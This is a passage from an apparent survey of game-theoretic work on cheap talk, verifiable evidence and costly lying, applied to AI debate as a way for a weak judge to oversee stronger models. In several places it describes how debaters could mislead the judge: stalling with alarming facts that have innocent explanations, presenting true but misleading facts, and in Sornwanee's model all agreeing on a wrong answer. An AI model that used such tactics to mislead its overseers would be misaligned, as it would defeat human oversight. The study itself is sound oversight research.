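*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies senders whose interests are just as opposed but who speak through experiments whose results the receiver sees. Zero-sum competition leads to full revelation in that setting, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the failure in the derivation above. The debaters there have the same motive to expose each other but no means of doing so, because the judge can't check their claims.

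### Two hidden coins

The proof works only if both debaters know the answer. To see why, suppose someone has tossed two fair coins and hidden them. Answer A is right if the coins match, and answer B if they differ. The debater for A has seen only the first coin, and the debater for B only the second. The judge has seen neither, so she starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being right.

The judge asks both debaters to write down, at the same time, what they saw. If the reports match she picks A, and otherwise B. Suppose the debater for B is honest. The debater for A wants the reports to match but doesn't know what the other coin shows. Whether it writes heads or tails, it has a 50% chance of a match, so it may as well be honest. The same goes for its opponent. Honesty on both sides is therefore an equilibrium in which the judge is always right.

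This is consistent with the minimax theorem. The game still has a value of 1/2, and each debater wins half the time. But the debater for A wins every time the coins match and never when they differ. The debater for B tells the truth about its own coin only because it doesn't know whether the coins match. If it knew that they matched, it would lie to avoid losing.

But neither debater strictly prefers honesty, and very small changes destroy the equilibrium. If the debater for A even slightly suspects that the other coin shows heads, it does better by writing heads regardless of what it saw. If the debaters speak in turn, the second can always choose a report that wins under the judge's rule. If the coins were linked so that they matched 70% of the time, the debater for B would do better by reporting the opposite of what it saw. The example shows that the zero-sum result can fail when knowledge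 is split between the debaters, but the equilibrium is too fragile for a debate that has to work in practice.

### The worst case and the best case

The analysis of competitive debate by Chen and colleagues reaches a weaker conclusion than the minimax argument. They assume that the judge chooses her rule first and that the debaters then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for her. Their Proposition 2.4 states that her resulting error rate is $R_0$, the error rate of an ideal judge who decides without the debate, so competition is not guaranteed to reduce her error rate below $R_0$.

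In their proof, they assert without justification that the debaters' best strategies carry no information about the answer. The minimax theorem provides the justification. Whatever rule the judge picks, both debaters can play safe strategies that ignore everything they know, and neither can then gain by switching. In the coin example, each debater would toss a fresh coin and report the result. The reports would match half the time, and the judge would be right half the time.

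The difference between the two results affects how to interpret successful experiments. Chen and colleagues say that their proposition leaves room for informative equilibria, and they interpret published cases in which competitive debate helped a judge as examples of debaters reaching one. This is possible if each debater knows something that the other doesn't. If both know the answer, no equilibrium improves the verdicts. As with a lone consultant, a gain would then mean that the debate wasn't purely cheap talk or that the debaters weren't playing their best.

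They also rank competitive debate below collaborative debate, in which the debaters aim to inform the judge. But they score collaborative debate by its best equilibrium and competitive debate by its worst, so some of the gap comes from the definitions. If they had scored competitive debate by its best equilibrium too, its error rate in the coin example would have been zero.

### Asking each adviser the right question

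Advisers who are neither allies nor exact opposites can be far more useful. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when the state has more than one dimension, two advisers can almost always reveal it completely, however much their interests conflict with the receiver's.

Suppose a council must decide how much to spend on schools and on roads. One adviser wants too much spent on schools, the other wants too much spent on roads, and neither is biased about the other budget. The council asks the first about roads and the second about schools, and believes both. The first adviser wants a bigger school budget, but his advice can affect only the road budget, where he wants what the council wants.

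The biases don't have to line up neatly with the two budgets. Say schools need $2 million and roads $5 million. The first adviser wants an extra $1 million for schools, and the second wants an extra $1 million for each. The council now asks the second adviser what schools need and the first what the total should be. If both are honest, it hears $2 million and $7 million, and works out that roads need $5 million. If the first adviser inflates the total to $8 million, the extra million goes to roads, where he doesn't want it. The second adviser would like a bigger total, but she can't change it. If she says schools need $3 million, roads get only $4 million, which leaves her worse off.

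The general construction uses a little vector algebra. Let $\theta$ be the state and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the advisers' biases, all of them now vectors. Adviser 1 reports $r_1 = x_2 \cdot \theta$ and adviser 2 reports $r_2 = x_1 \cdot \theta$, so each reports how far the state extends in the direction of the other's bias. The receiver chooses the action $y$ that satisfies

$$x_2 \cdot y = r_1, \qquad x_1 \cdot y = r_2.$$

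If adviser 2 is honest, any error $d = y - \theta$ that adviser 1 causes must satisfy $x_1 \cdot d = 0$. In other words, he can move the action only at right angles to his own bias. His loss is then

$$|d - x_1|^2 = |d|^2 + |x_1|^2,$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. He strictly prefers to tell the truth, and the length of $x_1$ makes no difference.

Battaglini's 1999 draft describes several advantages of this equilibrium. With quadratic payoffs, the advisers can't profit by agreeing on a pair of lies, because at least one of them would want to break the agreement. They don't need to know the strength of each other's biases, although everyone has to know the directions. Since each adviser answers a different question, their reports can never contradict each other, so the receiver never has to decide what to believe after a contradiction.

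The construction fails when the advisers' biases are parallel, which includes pointing in exactly opposite directions, because both advisers would then be answering the same question. In this model, turning the biases very slightly out of line restores full revelation. But no such change is possible for debaters in a zero-sum contest over two verdicts, however many dimensions the underlying question has.

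### When the reports contradict each other

With only one dimension, both advisers answer the same question, and the receiver needs a plan for when their answers differ. Battaglini shows that when opposed advisers report at the same time, an equilibrium with full revelation exists if and only if their biases add up to no more than half the range. The head and the controller, with biases of $200,000 each, satisfy this condition.

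Suppose the controller says that the department needs $500,000 and the head says $600,000. If the controller is right, the head lied and would be pleased with any grant between $500,000 and $900,000. If the head is right, the controller lied and would be pleased with any grant between $200,000 and $600,000. To deter both lies, the director has to grant at most $200,000 or at least $900,000. The definition of equilibrium permits this, since the reports never differ in equilibrium and she may believe anything when they do. But she would have to conclude from two reports $100,000 apart that both are wrong by at least $300,000.

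Battaglini tests such equilibria by supposing that each adviser has a tiny chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. Contradictory reports can then result from honest mistakes, and a director who reasons correctly must respond to them sensibly. With one dimension, no equilibrium survives in which both advisers report what they saw and the director always learns the state. When the biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives in one dimension, but the construction with two dimensions still does.

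The objections in the sequential game are also sensitive to small errors. If the need is $300,000 and the controller honestly misreads it as $290,000, the head's best response is to object, and the director grants $690,000.

How much a noisy adviser can convey depends heavily on the kind of noise. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, keep the rare but possibly large mistakes and show that the receiver can still learn almost everything if the range of states is wide compared with the biases. They cut the range into many small cells and give each cell a two-digit label. One adviser reports the first digit and the other reports the second. As with the two coins, either report reveals little without the other. The labels are arranged out of numerical order, so that changing one digit always moves the receiver's action much further than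 either adviser would want.

This breaks down if the advisers' observations are always slightly off. An adviser who sees a state near the edge of a cell can't be sure which cell the other adviser has in mind, and a mismatch of digits would move the action far away. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that essentially the only equilibria that survive a broad class of such small errors are those in which the advisers reveal an interval and just one of them changes his message at each boundary. That adviser has to be indifferent there, as in the model with one adviser. Full revelation is impossible however wide the range is and however many advisers the receiver consults.

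In the best equilibrium of this sort for the head and the controller, the interval after a boundary is 0.8 longer than the one before it if the head changes his message there, and 0.8 shorter if the controller does, so only three intervals fit. The head reveals whether the need is above $67,000, and the controller reveals whether it is above $933,000. The expected loss is 0.0543, only about a tenth less than the 0.0608 with one adviser, and ten times the 0.0053 of the sequential game without noise. Opposed advisers are still the better choice in this setting. Lu finds that when the range is wide, the best pair is the least biased adviser on each side, and further advisers typically add little.

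### Limits on what the receiver can do, and unknown biases

Battaglini's two-dimensional construction lets the state be any point in the plane, but real budgets can't be negative. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows why this matters, using an example in which a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. Suppose the budget is $100 billion and the left-wing analyst truthfully says that the military needs $60 billion. If the right-wing analyst says that education needs $50 billion, the two amounts exceed the budget, so the reports can't both be right and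 the policymaker again faces the problem of contradictory reports.

She could respond by giving everything to health care. Neither analyst could then gain by lying, because the left-wing analyst would get nothing for education and the right-wing analyst nothing for the military. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the set of states is bounded, full revelation is possible under arbitrarily large biases only if both advisers have the same least-favored policy. The triangle of possible budgets has such a policy at one corner. On a disc, which has no corners, two advisers share a worst policy only if their biases point in exactly the same direction. Otherwise, full revelation is possible when the biases are small but not when they are large.

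Giving health care the whole budget because two reports slightly exceed it is hardly more believable than the director's wild grants. So Ambrus and Takahashi also consider a stricter requirement, that reports close to each other must lead to a decision close to both. On a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, this rules out full revelation however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction. Under mild conditions, the advisers can still convey some information even with enormous biases, as long as the biases don't point in exactly opposite directions.

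In the budget example, a gentler way for the policymaker to handle contradictions is to take the lower of the two figures for education and the lower of the two for the military, and give the rest to health care. If one analyst is honest, the other can only push these two budgets below their true needs. The left-wing analyst wants more for education and the correct amount for the military, so he gains nothing by lowering either, and the same reasoning applies to his colleague. Under this rule, small disagreements change the budget only slightly. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, develop a general version, which they call the min rule, and prove that it achieves full revelation whenever full revelation is possible.

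Meyer and colleagues also drop the assumption that the receiver knows the advisers' biases. Battaglini's method needs that knowledge, because the direction of each bias determines which question to ask the other adviser. Meyer and colleagues allow both the directions and the sizes to be uncertain, and find that full revelation is possible exactly when it would be possible for every pair of directions that might be the true one. This condition is demanding when the receiver knows little about her advisers, since a single response to contradictory reports has to deter advisers with any of the possible biases. Their notion of robustness is also weaker than Lu's, because it requires small discrepancies to have small effects but assumes that the advisers don't expect anyone to make mistakes.

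### Very many advisers

*Communication with Multiple Senders* (Kailin Chen, 2025) finds that the receiver can fail to learn the state even when she consults arbitrarily many advisers instead of two. Unlike opposed advisers, these all want the same thing. Each has his own noisy signal, so the receiver would learn the state if enough of them reported honestly.

An example is a non-binding shareholder vote on an acquisition. The manager sees how many shareholders approve and then decides whether to go ahead. Everyone wants the acquisition if it would be very profitable, and nobody does if it would be very unprofitable. In a middle state, the manager wants it, perhaps to run a larger company, but the shareholders don't.

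A shareholder's vote matters only if it tips the manager's decision. Suppose there are very many shareholders and their votes are informative. The manager will go ahead with the acquisition in the middle state as well as the good one, so the number of yes votes that just persuades her must lie between the numbers the bad and middle states would produce. A shareholder whose vote is decisive can therefore infer that the state is bad or middling. He opposes the acquisition in both, so he votes against it whatever his own signal was. Every shareholder reasons this way, so as the number of shareholders grows, each vote comes to carry almost no information.

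The total information in the votes is also limited. In any informative equilibrium, the manager and the shareholders must agree on what to do at every vote count she might see. They would disagree in the middle state if the votes revealed it, so the votes cannot fully reveal the state. As a result, the manager sometimes makes the wrong choice even in states where everyone's interests coincide. Kailin Chen shows that when the two sides also differ moderately in how much certainty they need before going ahead, an arbitrarily small chance of the middle state can reduce what the manager learns from almost everything to nothing.

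This assumes that the manager does whatever looks best to her once the votes are in. If she can instead commit in advance to choosing at random between two majority thresholds, she can get the right decision in every state as the number of shareholders grows. One threshold gives her the decision she wants if the shareholders vote honestly. The other gives them a reason to vote honestly by creating a second situation in which a single vote is decisive.

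## Theory: evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Opposed debaters don't improve the judge's verdicts if they can only make claims the judge can't verify, because each can make the same claims whichever answer is correct. When they have verifiable evidence, what they can show depends on the truth, so the judge can learn from what they show and sometimes from what they fail to show.

### How silence gives the truth away

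Suppose the department head has audited accounts that prove how much money his department needs. He can show them to the finance director or withhold them, but he can't alter them. The department needs $200,000, $400,000, $600,000, $800,000 or $1 million, each equally likely, and this time he wants the largest budget he can get.

If a head shows nothing, the director might begin by granting the average need, $600,000. But then a head who needs $800,000 or $1 million would show his accounts, so silence would mean a need of $600,000 or less, which averages $400,000. A head who needs $600,000 would then show his accounts too. The average of the remaining needs, $200,000 and $400,000, is $300,000, so a head who needs $400,000 would also show his. In the end the director grants $200,000 to anyone who stays silent, and she learns the exact need in every case.

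Economists call this unravelling. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Unravelling can make even a lone consultant fully informative. If the consultant for A can always prove A when A is correct, the judge picks B whenever no proof appears.

The director has to know that the accounts exist. Suppose half of all heads have no accounts to show. Heads who have accounts but need only $200,000 or $400,000 can then stay silent and pass for heads who have none. A director who reasons correctly grants about $514,000 after silence, so the heads hiding their accounts get more than they need, and those without accounts get less than they need on average. If only one head in ten lacks accounts, the director grants about $343,000 after silence, and only the head with the lowest need still hides the accounts.

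Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it looks for outside investors. The investors don't know when it started trading, so the manager can leave out the early part of the record. However long a record he shows, investors can't rule out that earlier results were worse. In equilibrium, he sometimes includes early losses that he could have left out, because investors treat a very short record as a bad sign.

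The director also has to know whether the head wants a large budget or a small one. If both are equally likely, she can't tell which accounts he would hide. A head who wants more money keeps quiet when his needs are low, and one who wants less keeps quiet when they are high, so the best she can do after silence is grant $600,000.

Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give a sharper version of this problem. A centrist incumbent who only wants to be re-elected knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would serve a voter better, and can prove it or say nothing. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent, so if she has no idea which challenger is better, she keeps the incumbent. In some equilibria she always learns the truth, but these require her to treat silence as strong evidence for one particular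 challenger. Nothing justifies that reading, because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules it out, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the incumbent says nothing and wins.

In an AI debate, the judge knows which way each debater leans because the rules assign the sides, but a weak judge usually doesn't know what evidence exists.

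### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts find that a decision maker doesn't need competing advisers if she reasons strategically and knows which facts to ask about and what the adviser's preferences are, as the director in the first example does. If she lacks these advantages, competition in general isn't enough to make up for that.

A naive director believes whatever accounts she sees and grants $600,000 if she sees none. The head, who wants a bigger budget, hides any accounts that show a need below $600,000. Consulting a deputy who also wants a bigger budget doesn't help, because he will hide the same accounts. But a controller who wants a smaller budget and has access to the same accounts will produce them whenever the need is below $600,000, and the head will produce them whenever it is above. If neither does, the need is $600,000, which is what she grants. The director therefore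 grants the right amount in every case without thinking about anybody's motives.

More generally, if the judge is about to make the wrong decision, anyone who prefers the right one and can prove the truth will do so, which prevents the mistake. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that sufficiently opposed interests can substitute for the judge's knowledge and sophistication. The same is true when she is trying to serve the advisers' welfare, since a decision that is worse for the group is worse for at least one member, who can object.

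In a zero-sum debate over two possible verdicts, one debater always wants the correct verdict. If that debater can prove its case in a form the judge can check, even a gullible judge is always right.

This fails if neither debater argues for the correct answer. Suppose one argues for A and the other for B, but the truth is C. Neither gains by proving C, and a naive judge will choose between A and B. A sceptical judge might notice that neither side has proved its case, but she would have to know that a proof should have been available.

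### Debaters who may have nothing to show

In the earlier example, the judge starts at 70% for A. If a consultant for A can prove its case in only half of the questions on which A is correct, it proves A in 35 out of 100 questions. In the other 65, A is correct in 35 and B in 30, so the judge still picks A. She is right 70 times in all, as she would have been without the consultant.

If we add a debater for B that can prove its case in half of the 30 questions on which B is correct, the judge switches to B in those 15 and is right in 85 in total. The opponent is useful here because its evidence can change her verdict.

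A judge must reach a decision even when neither side proves anything. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant must pay a plaintiff. She can verify what the two submit but not how much they know, so the unravelling argument does not apply. In some equilibria, she can still decide by a simple rule.

The burden of proof should fall on the party that could more easily produce evidence if it were right. Suppose A and B are each correct in 50 of 100 disputes. The party for A can prove its case in 40 of its 50, and the party for B in only 10 of its 50. When neither party proves its case, A is correct in 10 disputes and B in 40. The judge should therefore rule for B unless the party for A proves its case, and she will be right in 90 of the 100 disputes.

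An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the proof half the time, whichever side it favours, finds 50 proofs in 100 disputes, as many as the two parties produced together. When she finds nothing, she has to guess, so she is right in only 75 disputes. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) proves that an adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, and gives the allocation of the burden of proof as the reason. In an AI debate about whether a program contains a bug, one side can also prove its case more easily than the other. A debater that knows of a bug can usually demonstrate it, but proving that there is none may be very hard, so the debater who alleges a bug should have to show one.

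### A claim and a refutation

Debaters often can't prove the whole truth at once. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example in which very little evidence is still enough. A court must decide which of 1,000 possible amounts of damage a defendant has done. The plaintiff wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low award and has a separate document against each false amount, proving only that that amount is wrong.

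If the court hears only from the defendant, each document may rule out just one amount, so two documents could leave 998 possible amounts and 500 documents could leave 500. The court does far better if the plaintiff first names an amount and the defendant replies with one document. The court awards the minimum if the document refutes the claim, and the claimed amount if the defendant has no such document. The plaintiff then does best to claim the true amount, because it is the highest one the defendant can't refute.

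The plaintiff's claim is useful because it determines which document matters. The defendant has 999 true things to show, nearly all of them irrelevant, but with the claim the court knows to look for just one document.

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) work out how far this idea extends. Lipman calls their main rule "believe unless refuted". Debaters speak in turn, each claiming a state and showing evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first properly supported claim. If a later debater refutes it and properly supports another, she accepts that one instead. Her conclusion is the last claim she accepted.

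Proper support is necessary because the available evidence can't refute every false claim. Suppose a firm has earned $3 million, and anyone can document profits that exist but nobody can prove that there are no others. No document would refute a claim that the firm earned $5 million, so the judge has to require whoever makes that claim to document the full $5 million. Someone who claims $1 million can support it, but a debater who prefers a higher figure can then document all $3 million. Nobody can document more than that, so the judge concludes that the firm earned $3 million.

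The theorem requires that evidence which properly supports the true state can also refute any false claim the judge has accepted. It also requires that every debater get at least one turn and that their preferences conflict, so that for any two conclusions, some debater prefers the first and another prefers the second. In the simple version, all the debaters have the same evidence. Under these conditions, every equilibrium leads the judge to the truth. If she were heading for a false conclusion, some debater would prefer the true one. On his turn, he could refute the claim she had accepted and prove enough to replace it with the truth, and nobody could refute him afterwards. The judge needs to know what evidence would be available in each state, but she doesn't need to know which conclusions each debater prefers.

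### Debates with very few arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask what the judge should do when she doesn't have time to hear every relevant argument. In their model, five aspects of a question each favour debater 1 or debater 2, and the judge wants to side with the debater favoured by most of them. A debater can point only to aspects that favour it and can't make other claims.

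If the judge hears two arguments and both come from debater 1, her best rule is to split the aspects into a group of two and a group of three, and to side with debater 1 only if both arguments come from the same group. Any three aspects include two from the same group, so debater 1 always wins when it has a majority. The rule fails when debater 1 has exactly two aspects in its favour and both are in the same group, which is the case in 4 of the 32 possible states.

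If she instead hears one argument from debater 1 and then one from debater 2, the best rule goes wrong in only 3 states. One such rule is this:

| Debater 1 points to aspect | Debater 2 wins by answering with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The errors occur when the aspects in debater 1's favour are only 1 and 2, only 3 and 4, or only 1, 3 and 5. Debater 1 wins the first two cases without a majority of the aspects and loses the third despite having a majority.

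The rule looks arbitrary, and even inconsistent, because if debater 1 opens with either aspect 4 or aspect 5, the opponent can defeat that argument with the other. Lipman explains this by treating the opening argument as a claim about other aspects too. When debater 1 points to aspect 5, it is in effect claiming that aspects 1, 4 and 5 all favor it, and the opponent can refute this by showing that 1 or 4 does not.

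Any of ten sets of three aspects could give debater 1 a majority, but it has only five possible opening arguments to signal which set it has. If it could also say which three aspects favour it, the judge would make no errors. Debater 2 would refute a false list by pointing to an aspect on it that actually favours debater 2, and if debater 2 did not do so, the judge would side with debater 1. As in Lipman's court, unsupported claims become useful when the other side can answer them with evidence.

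### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) brings verifiable evidence into a model of AI debate. The model describes the world by a long list of features, like the pixels in the digit experiment. Two fully informed debaters each answer with a number between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing features for *N* rounds. A debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief, relative to its opponent's answer. Debaters can't lie about features, because the model assumes the judge could check and punish any lie the opponent pointed out.

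If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features by itself. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and it is safe only if all 20 of its joints are sound. The judge initially thinks each joint is as likely to be faulty as sound. All 20 are in fact sound. In ten rounds, the debater for "safe" can show her ten sound joints. Its opponent has no faulty joint to show, so it brings up irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. The judge now puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 1 in 1,024, since the other ten joints would all have to be sound.

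But this judge ignores how the debaters chose their evidence, as Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote. The opponent knows every joint and needs to point to only one faulty joint, so a sceptical judge who saw it spend ten turns on paint would conclude that none is faulty. The debate therefore contained enough evidence to settle the question, and the naive judge failed to use it.

Scepticism is less helpful if the question is whether the number of faulty joints is odd. With the same 50% prior, a judge who has seen 19 joints is still at 50%, and no single joint favours either side. If the debate is too short for one debater to reveal every joint, both do best by answering 1/2, even though the true answer is always 0 or 1. If the judge expects faults to be rare, she becomes confident after every turn that she has seen the last fault. Each new fault then reverses her opinion, and the debater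 who speaks last wins.

The solution from Lipman's court also works here. One debater makes a claim about the condition of each of the 20 joints. If its answer about odd or even is wrong, at least one entry in the list must be wrong, and the opponent can expose the error by revealing that joint. Kovařík and Carey's basic model doesn't allow such broad claims, but they suspect these claims are critical to the success of debate.

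Their model also allows stalling. A dishonest debater can reveal an alarming fact that has an innocent explanation, and the honest debater must then spend a turn explaining it. If each such fact takes several turns to explain, a few are enough to use up the debate.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. Suppose the judge's final answer is 40% if one debater goes first and 70% if the other does. Any answer from 40% to 70% is then optimal for the debaters, and whatever the truth is, at least one of those answers is off by 15 points or more. A large effect of order therefore suggests that the debate may be inaccurate, but the lack of one does little to show that it is accurate.

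Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, so that each multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The debater for A has ten arguments that each double the odds in A's favour. The debater for B has two that each multiply the odds by four in B's favour. If the judge starts at even odds and hears everything, she reaches 64 to 1 for A. If each debater can present only two arguments, she reaches 4 to 1 for B, whatever order they speak in. She has heard the best evidence on each side but doesn't know how much more there was.

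Short debates are more accurate when most of the evidence matters little. Kovařík and Carey consider features of steadily declining importance, which the debaters reveal one binary digit at a time. After $N$ rounds, the error is at most a constant divided by $2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}$, so after 25 rounds it is at most 1/32 of that constant.

### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

The judge in the last example needed to know that A had ten arguments and B only two. Heckett and Conitzer show how she can estimate these numbers without hearing every argument, if she can commit to a rule in advance.

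In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 rises, and 32 of them support one side and 8 the other, but he doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists who know every case argue for opposite sides. He has time to check only four examples from each. Since both can easily find four, the examples tell him nothing by themselves. (If he could check nine from each, he could simply ask for nine, and one economist would fail.)

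The politician can use the fact that the economist with 32 examples has more to choose from. Suppose first that each economist submits one example. The politician publishes a random ranking of all the possible examples in advance and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked example that supports its side. Each of the 40 examples is equally likely to be ranked highest, and 8 of them support the wrong side, so the politician chooses wrongly 20% of the time.

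He does far better by ranking sets of four. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets, while the one with 8 can form only 70. The chance that the wrong side has the best-ranked set is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{32}{4}+\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{70}{36{,}030} \approx 0.2\%.$$

He still checks only eight examples. A lead of 4 to 1 in examples has become a lead of more than 500 to 1 in sets, because each extra example can combine with all the others.

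Heckett and Conitzer prove this bound in general. Some ranking rule always keeps the error rate at or below the average share of available arguments held by the side that should lose. Neither debater needs to know which arguments its opponent has, because submitting its own highest-ranked argument is always optimal.

If each economist knows the other's examples, the politician can cut the error further. He highlights each possible set of four examples for each economist at random, with a probability of about 0.45%, and announces that a highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, he tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. The economist with 8 examples has on average 0.3 highlighted sets, and the one with 32 has about 162. With so many to choose from, the economist with 32 examples can almost always find one that beats every set the other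 could present. Heckett and Conitzer put the error of the best such rule at no more than 0.0035%.

The error can fall much faster when the debaters know each other's arguments. The lowest possible error then falls faster than any power of *n/m*, where the side that should win has at least *m* available arguments and the other has at most *n*. Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which, without that knowledge, no rule can bring the error below *n*/2*m*, so the simple ranking is within a factor of two of the best possible.

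Extra arguments for the right side can even make the judge less accurate if the debaters can't see each other's arguments. Suppose the judge decides by the rules of rock, paper, scissors. If the debater who should win always holds only the item that beats its opponent's, the judge is never wrong. If that debater instead holds all three items but doesn't know which one its opponent has, it has to guess, and no rule the judge could use brings her error below 1/6.

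Finding the best rule is hard in general. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. In the politician's case, a full rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. He can avoid writing it out by using a random ranking, but the economists still have to find their best-ranked sets.

These rules also measure only how many admissible arguments each side has. They work in the minimum-wage example because the politician has decided that the side with more historical examples is right. If an AI debater can find thousands of true but misleading facts for the wrong answer, the same rules will reward it.

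### Judges who ignore how evidence was selected

The naive judge in the bridge example treated the evidence as if nobody had picked it. Some recent models assume a judge who makes this mistake, in order to study whether the rules of the debate can correct for it.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider many studies of the same question. One fifth of them give the value 9 and four fifths give 4, so the true average is 5. Two advocates each own half of the studies. One wants the decision to be as high as possible and the other as low as possible. They can withhold studies but not alter them, and the judge simply averages the studies she sees.

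If each advocate gets half the space and chooses what to show, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the judge estimates 6.5. The equal split gives the rare value as much influence as the common one.

Cao and Sun's remedy is to give every study its own space before anyone knows its result, and to leave that space empty if the owner withholds the study. The high-side advocate then fills a fifth of its space with 9s, and the low-side advocate fills four fifths of its space with 4s. The visible record is 20% 9s and 80% 4s, so the judge gets the right answer without making any correction. In equilibrium, each advocate releases the studies on its own side of the judge's final decision, because only those move the average in the direction it wants.

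The result requires both advocates to draw their studies from the same population. Otherwise, the right division of space can depend on the unknown truth. The judge's estimate is also less precise than if she saw every study. By Cao and Sun's formula, its variance in this example is 36% higher, so she would need about 36% more studies to make up for it.

An ordinary AI debate is closer to the version that produces 6.5. Each debater gets the same number of turns and fills them with its best arguments, however unusual they are. Applying the remedy would require listing the possible pieces of evidence before the debaters know what each one shows. This may be feasible for a fixed set of experiments, but it is hardly feasible for arguments that the debaters make up as they go.

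In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), the judge makes the same mistake, but the debaters choose their own answers. They answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge has to accept that answer. Otherwise, each debater presents a piece of evidence for its own answer in every round, and the judge treats all the evidence as independent. A debater can always find evidence for either answer, though evidence for the true one may be slightly stronger or weaker. The supporters of the winning answer share the reward equally. The debaters may also care very slightly about whether the judge is right.

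Suppose true answers are slightly easier to support, and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that if there are two possible answers and the debate is long enough, an even number of debaters will all give the correct answer, while an odd number will all give the wrong one.

Two debaters illustrate the even case. If they disagree, each side presents the same number of pieces of evidence, and the right answer wins because its evidence is slightly stronger. So if the first debater gives the wrong answer, the second gives the right one and takes the whole reward. The first debater anticipates this and gives the right answer, and the second gives the same answer to get half the reward instead of nothing.

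With three debaters, one answer always has more supporters, and it wins because they present more evidence. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result and gets half the reward either way. Because it slightly prefers the judge to be mistaken, it picks the wrong answer. The first two foresee this and give the wrong answer from the start, so all three agree and no debate takes place.

Sornwanee also proves the reverse. If true answers are slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, an odd number of debaters leads the judge to the correct answer and an even number to the wrong one. This is because an even number of debaters can tie, and the outcome then depends on the strength of the evidence. With an odd number, it depends on the debaters' own preferences.

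These results depend on several assumptions. If three debaters had to answer at the same time, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood would both be equilibria, because a lone dissenter would lose either way. If the rules assigned two debaters to opposite answers, as with A and B, neither could join the other to share the reward, and the answer with the stronger evidence would win. The results also depend on the judge's mistake of letting the number of arguments sway her, although every debater can always produce another one. If she knew that true answers were slightly harder to support, she could compare one argument from each side and choose the answer whose argument was weaker.

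## Theory: costly lies and reporting rules fixed in advance

When a debater can lie, but only at a cost, the case falls between claims that anyone can make freely and evidence that nobody can forge. Kartik analyzes this case for a single sender, and in the budget example even a modest cost makes a large difference.

### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Suppose again that the department head wants $25,000 more than his department needs. He has to name a figure of at most $1 million, and claiming $m$ when the department needs $\theta$ now lowers his payoff by $k(m-\theta)^2$, with $k = 1/4$. Misstating the need by $100,000 therefore hurts him as much as a budget that misses his ideal by $50,000.

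He won't be honest, because even if the director believed him, a small exaggeration would hurt him very little and bring the budget closer to what he wants. She expects him to exaggerate and subtracts from his figure accordingly, so he has to exaggerate to keep her from underestimating his need. If he needs $400,000 and says so, she concludes that he needs about $302,000.

To see how far he goes, suppose every claim exceeds the truth by the same amount $d$ and the director deducts it. Claiming an extra dollar then brings an extra dollar of budget. His budget is $b$ short of his ideal, so a slightly larger one is worth $2b$ per unit to him, while the cost of lying rises by $2kd$ per unit. The two balance when $d = b/k$, which is $100,000 here. Kartik's exact solution is

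$$m - \theta = \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - e^{-km/b}\right),$$

so the exaggeration starts at zero in the lowest state and soon approaches $b/k$. A head who needs $100,000 asks for about $184,000, and one who needs $400,000 asks for about $499,000. The director works backwards from the claim to the true need, and the head pays for a lie that gains him nothing.

This stops working near the top, where he has no larger figure to name. Every head who needs more than about $900,000 asks for $1 million, and the director, who can't tell them apart, grants $950,000. A head who needs exactly $900,000 wants $925,000, which is halfway between that grant and the $900,000 he would get if she could identify him. Raising the cost of lying shrinks this group but never removes it. If there were no upper limit on claims, the director could always learn how much the head needs, however small the cost of lying.

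The director's expected loss is now about 0.00008, a hundredth of what it was with cheap talk, and her typical error falls from $91,000 to about $9,000. She also does better than she would by letting the head set the budget, and Kartik's calculations indicate that this is true for every bias once $k$ is at least 1/4.

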